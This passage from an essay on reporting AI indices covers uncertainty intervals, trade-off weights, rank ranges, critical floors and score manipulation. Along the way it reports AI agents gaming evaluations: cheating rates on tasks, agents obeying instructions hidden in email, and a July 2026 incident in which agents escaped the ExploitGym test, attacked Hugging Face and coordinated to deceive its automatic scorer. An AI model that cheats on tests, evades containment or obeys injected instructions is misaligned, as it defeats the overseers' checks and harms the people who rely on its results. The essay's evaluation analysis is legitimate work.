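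4. State the weights as trades. Few people can judge whether 20% is a fair weight, but most can judge whether finishing 20 more tasks makes up for 40 more security failures.
5. Report how much of the evidence is missing and how the score treats it. Otherwise readers will take a guess for a measurement.
6. Give a rank range instead of an exact rank, so that a move from fourth to sixth place doesn't become news when chance could explain it.
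7. Report critical indicators separately, each with a floor. Da Silva Vieira and colleagues go further and would cap the total once an indicator crosses its limit, however good the others are.
8. List important combinations of factors that nobody has tested. Separate results for each factor can all be reassuring when the combination is dangerous.
9. Give the version of the index, the version of the system and the date of the evidence. Without the index version, GPT-5.2 appears to have dropped from 73 to 51.
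10. Publish enough data for others to recalculate the score with different weights or a different rule.

### One agent, reported twice

Suppose a publisher tests twelve AI agents for office work and reports one of them like this:

Agent K: 79 out of 100, 3rd of 12.

Here is the same result with the other information included:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Helps firms with fewer than 50 staff choose an agent to handle email and invoices |
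| Total | 71 to 81, depending on one undisclosed indicator; 68 to 84 with sampling error |
| Profile | Completes tasks: 84. Stays within its permissions: 92. Resists hidden instructions: 58. Reports its own mistakes: 75. Developer's response to incidents: not disclosed |
| What the interval covers | Chance in the choice of 200 trials per test, at the 95% level. It omits grading errors, the choice of tests and doubts about the weights |
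| Trades | The weights are 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%. Completing 20 more of the 200 tasks makes up for obeying 40 more of the 200 hidden instructions |
| Missing evidence | 10% of the weight, left open from 0 to 100 |
| Rank range | 2nd to 8th of 12 |
| Floor | Failed. The minimum for resisting hidden instructions is 80, and the agent scored 58 (95% interval 51 to 65) |
| Not tested | Reading outside email and paying invoices in the same task without a person's approval |
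| Version | Index 2.1, Agent K 3.2, tests run 2–13 November 2026 |
| Data | The result of every trial, and a spreadsheet in which readers can change the weights |

The short version leaves out that the publisher got 79 by filling in the missing indicator with the agent's own average. More seriously, it leaves out that the agent obeyed 42% of the instructions that testers had hidden in its email. A small firm that saw only the short version might give the agent access to both the company's inbox and its bank account. Nobody tested that combination, since the email test put no money at risk and the invoice test included no hostile email.

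If there is room for only one line, the publisher could write "Fails on hidden instructions; otherwise 68 to 84, 2nd to 8th of 12." This is longer than the bare score but still fits in a table.

The trades in the example are simple because the index uses an ordinary average. For the generalised mean, da Silva Vieira and colleagues give the rate at which one indicator must rise to make up for a small fall in another:

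rise needed in k per point lost in j = (wⱼ / wₖ) × (xₖ / xⱼ)^(1 − p)

With an ordinary average (p = 1), Agent K must gain half a point for completing tasks to offset each point it loses for resisting hidden instructions. With a geometric mean (p = 0), it would have to gain 0.72 points at its current scores, and 2.1 points if its resistance score were 20. A publisher that uses a rule whose trade-offs change with the scores should therefore report them at several score levels, including very low ones, where Ravallion found a year of life valued at 50 cents.

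### What four publishers provide

The four trackers compared below are the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, the Epoch Capabilities Index, the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index and Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its tracker, the newest of the four, on 1 December 2026. It covers 17 benchmarks, including one that measures reward hacking (cheating to get a good result without properly doing the task), and its front page shows no overall score.

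| | Intelligence Index | Capabilities Index | AI Safety Index | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | Overall intelligence of language models | General capability | How responsibly companies develop and deploy AI | How often agents cheat on ordinary tasks |
| Profile | Results on nine tests | Scores on separate benchmarks | Six domain grades | Separate rates for other hazards |
| Uncertainty | Number of repeats for each test; no interval in the summary of the index | 90% interval for each model | No interval beside the scores; a list of limitations | Confidence intervals |
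| Weights | A percentage for each test | Estimated from the scores | Equal for domains; reviewers decide within them | Average of 25 scenarios |
| Missing evidence | Warns that questions blocked by a provider may lower a score | Excludes models with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90% | Names the companies that did not answer its survey | Gives the number of models tested |
| Critical results | Zero on some tasks for a serious error | None, as it measures capability | Separate grade for existential safety, but no floor | Separate rates for chemical and biological misuse |
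| Version and date | Numbered versions since January 2024 | Periodic updates | Evidence up to 3 June 2026 | List of changes; a date for each chart |
| Data | Methods and prompts; some tests private | Equations, and both ends of each interval | Grading sheets and survey answers; individual grades confidential | Results free to reuse; test questions private |

Epoch AI is the clearest about its interval, since its *Methodology* states that the interval is relative to the two anchor models. Artificial Analysis has the best record of versions, and in August it showed 95% confidence intervals on its leaderboards for image and video models. But when it changed its graders that month, it announced simply that Claude Opus 5 was still first with a score of 63.

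Readers cannot reproduce the Future of Life Institute's totals from its letter grades. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai have the same grade in five domains, and Alibaba has the better grade in governance, a D- against an F. Yet Z.ai has the higher total, 0.88 against 0.87. Converting the six letters back to numbers and averaging them gives Alibaba 0.68 and Z.ai 0.57. The institute evidently calculated the totals by averaging more precise domain scores, and rounded those scores to letters only afterward. Publishing the domain scores would let readers reproduce the totals without revealing how any reviewer voted.

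Gray Swan's cheating rate is also a composite. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each agent works through 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five runs of each variant. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs. An agent would get about the same rate by cheating occasionally in many scenarios or every time in just one, since one scenario in 25 is 4%. In the second case, the average would badly mislead a company whose work resembles that scenario. Gray Swan publishes the results for each environment, so readers can check for this.

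The interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Google's Gemini 4 Neon cheated in 8.0% of runs. If Gray Swan had about as much data on both models and their errors were independent, the gap between the two models' rates would be about 1.4 times its standard error, so it could easily be chance. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of runs, and its gap from Claude is too large to be easily explained by chance.

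Other testers define cheating differently, so their rates aren't comparable with Gray Swan's. The UK's AI Security Institute counts a model as cheating when it goes outside the scope of the task or does something the rules explicitly prohibit. The institute uses an AI monitor to find these cases and treats its figures as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some. A model could therefore get a lower rate from the institute than from Gray Swan without behaving any better.

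Gray Swan's decision to keep the hazards separate also seems right. OpenAI and Anthropic models took the first seven places for cheating, but Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions. A combined score would have hidden this from a company that mainly wants an agent to read email from strangers.

### Whether readers lose trust

Publishers may worry that this detail will confuse readers or make the publisher look unsure. The best-known evidence on trust comes from five experiments with 5,780 people, which Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues published in 2020. Participants saw facts and figures, such as unemployment statistics, with or without a statement of uncertainty. One experiment used a real article on the BBC News website.

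When a figure was given as a numerical range, people noticed the uncertainty, but their trust in the number and its source fell only slightly, if at all. Trust fell more when a vague verbal warning said the figure might be higher or lower. This suggests reporting an AI index score as "68 to 84" instead of "79, though there is some uncertainty". However, people may react differently to a ranking of companies they have strong opinions about than to official statistics.

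The effect of reporting uncertainty also depends on the kind of uncertainty. In a 2020 review of earlier experiments, Abel Gustafson and Ronald Rice found that quantified error ranges usually had neutral or positive effects, while signs that experts disagreed tended to have negative ones. The Future of Life Institute's main uncertainty is disagreement between reviewers, so reporting it may reduce readers' trust. But leaving it out would hide the most important information about the institute's grades.

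Reporting a score with false confidence can reduce trust more if the score later changes. In a 2022 experiment in Britain, Eleonore Batteux and colleagues gave people either a confident or a more cautious announcement about a new COVID-19 vaccine, then showed them information that contradicted it. The contradiction reduced trust more after the confident announcement. Similar reversals are common with AI indices, because a new version or a corrected grading program can change scores that readers had taken as settled.

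Confusion is a bigger problem than distrust. In 2005 Sarah Belia and colleagues asked researchers who had published in scientific journals to judge from error bars whether two averages differed significantly, and many made serious mistakes. Jake Hofman, Daniel Goldstein and Jessica Hullman found in 2020 that people who saw an interval for an average tended to overestimate how much a treatment would help an individual. People who saw a range showing how much individual results varied did better.

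Readers of a leaderboard could mistake a precisely measured gap between two models for a large one. Suppose model A solves 63% of tasks and model B 60%, and their successes are independent. Even if a huge test established this gap almost exactly, A would outperform B on only 25% of tasks and do worse on 22%, and the two would tie on the rest. Leaderboards would be much clearer if they printed these percentages next to the confidence interval for the gap.

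### Pressure on a published score

An index that people pay attention to gives them a reason to influence it. The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked up to 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to run a company. In 2012, Vladimir Putin ordered Russia's government to raise the country from 120th place to 20th by 2018. The Bank also sold some governments advice on how to improve their results.

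The Bank ended the index in September 2021 after finding irregularities in the data for four countries. The outside law firm WilmerHale investigated and reported that senior managers had pressured staff over China's position in the 2018 edition while the Bank was seeking more capital from its members. Staff changed some of the data, which raised China's score by roughly one point out of 100 and its rank from 85th to 78th. Kristalina Georgieva, who was the Bank's chief executive when the data were changed, rejected the findings about her role. The International Monetary Fund, which she led by 2021, kept her on after its board reviewed the matter.

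One point moved China seven places because so many countries had similar scores. If the Bank had published rank ranges, China's range would surely have been much wider than seven places, and there would have been less to gain from changing the data. Rank ranges therefore discourage manipulation of an index as well as informing its readers.

In April 2025, Meta announced that its new Llama 4 Maverick model had a rating of 1417 on Chatbot Arena, which put it in second place. As the announcement mentioned, that rating was for an experimental version tuned for conversation. The version Meta released ranked 32nd when the Arena added it. *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper published that month by Shivalika Singh and colleagues, counted 27 variants that Meta had tested privately on the Arena before the launch.

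Testing many variants can raise a score even if none is better than the others. If 27 equally good variants each have a rating with a standard error of 10 points, the highest will be about 20 points too high on average. Publishers can prevent this by naming the exact version they tested and reporting how many variants a company entered. Such errors can spread from one index to another. For example, the Future of Life Institute consulted Arena rankings when choosing which companies to grade in 2026.

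AI agents can also game a score. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym and attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, looking for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer. A company can therefore get an inflated score without any of its staff intending to cheat.

Keeping test questions secret helps prevent some gaming, which is partly why Artificial Analysis added private tests in September. A reasonable compromise between secrecy and outside checks is to keep the questions private, publish the result of every trial, and let a few independent auditors inspect the questions and grading. Without auditors, readers have to trust the publisher. Gray Swan, for example, pays for its public tests itself but also sells private ones to AI developers, though it has a written policy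 on conflicts of interest.

### When to publish no total

The World Bank replaced Doing Business with Business Ready, which scores economies on separate topics and gives no overall ranking. The same choice makes sense for an AI index whose indicators call for different responses. A developer should strengthen the safeguards if a model is too willing to help with biological weapons, and change its training if it flatters users. An average of the two results would not show which change is needed.

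A total is also a poor choice when a single failure should rule a system out. A hospital that needs an agent to protect patient records should get a list of the agents that pass each requirement.

Sometimes the evidence is too thin to justify a single score. Giving a company a D- and a score to two decimal places is misleading if the company has disclosed so little that it might deserve a B. A ranking is misleading if most systems could take almost any place under defensible weights, and a total is misleading if the danger depends mainly on an untested combination.

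In these cases a publisher can offer a dashboard of perhaps five to ten indicators and let readers set their own weights if they want a total. The publisher still influences what readers conclude by choosing the indicators and their order. Readers will also compare the numbers, so each needs its own interval, version and date.
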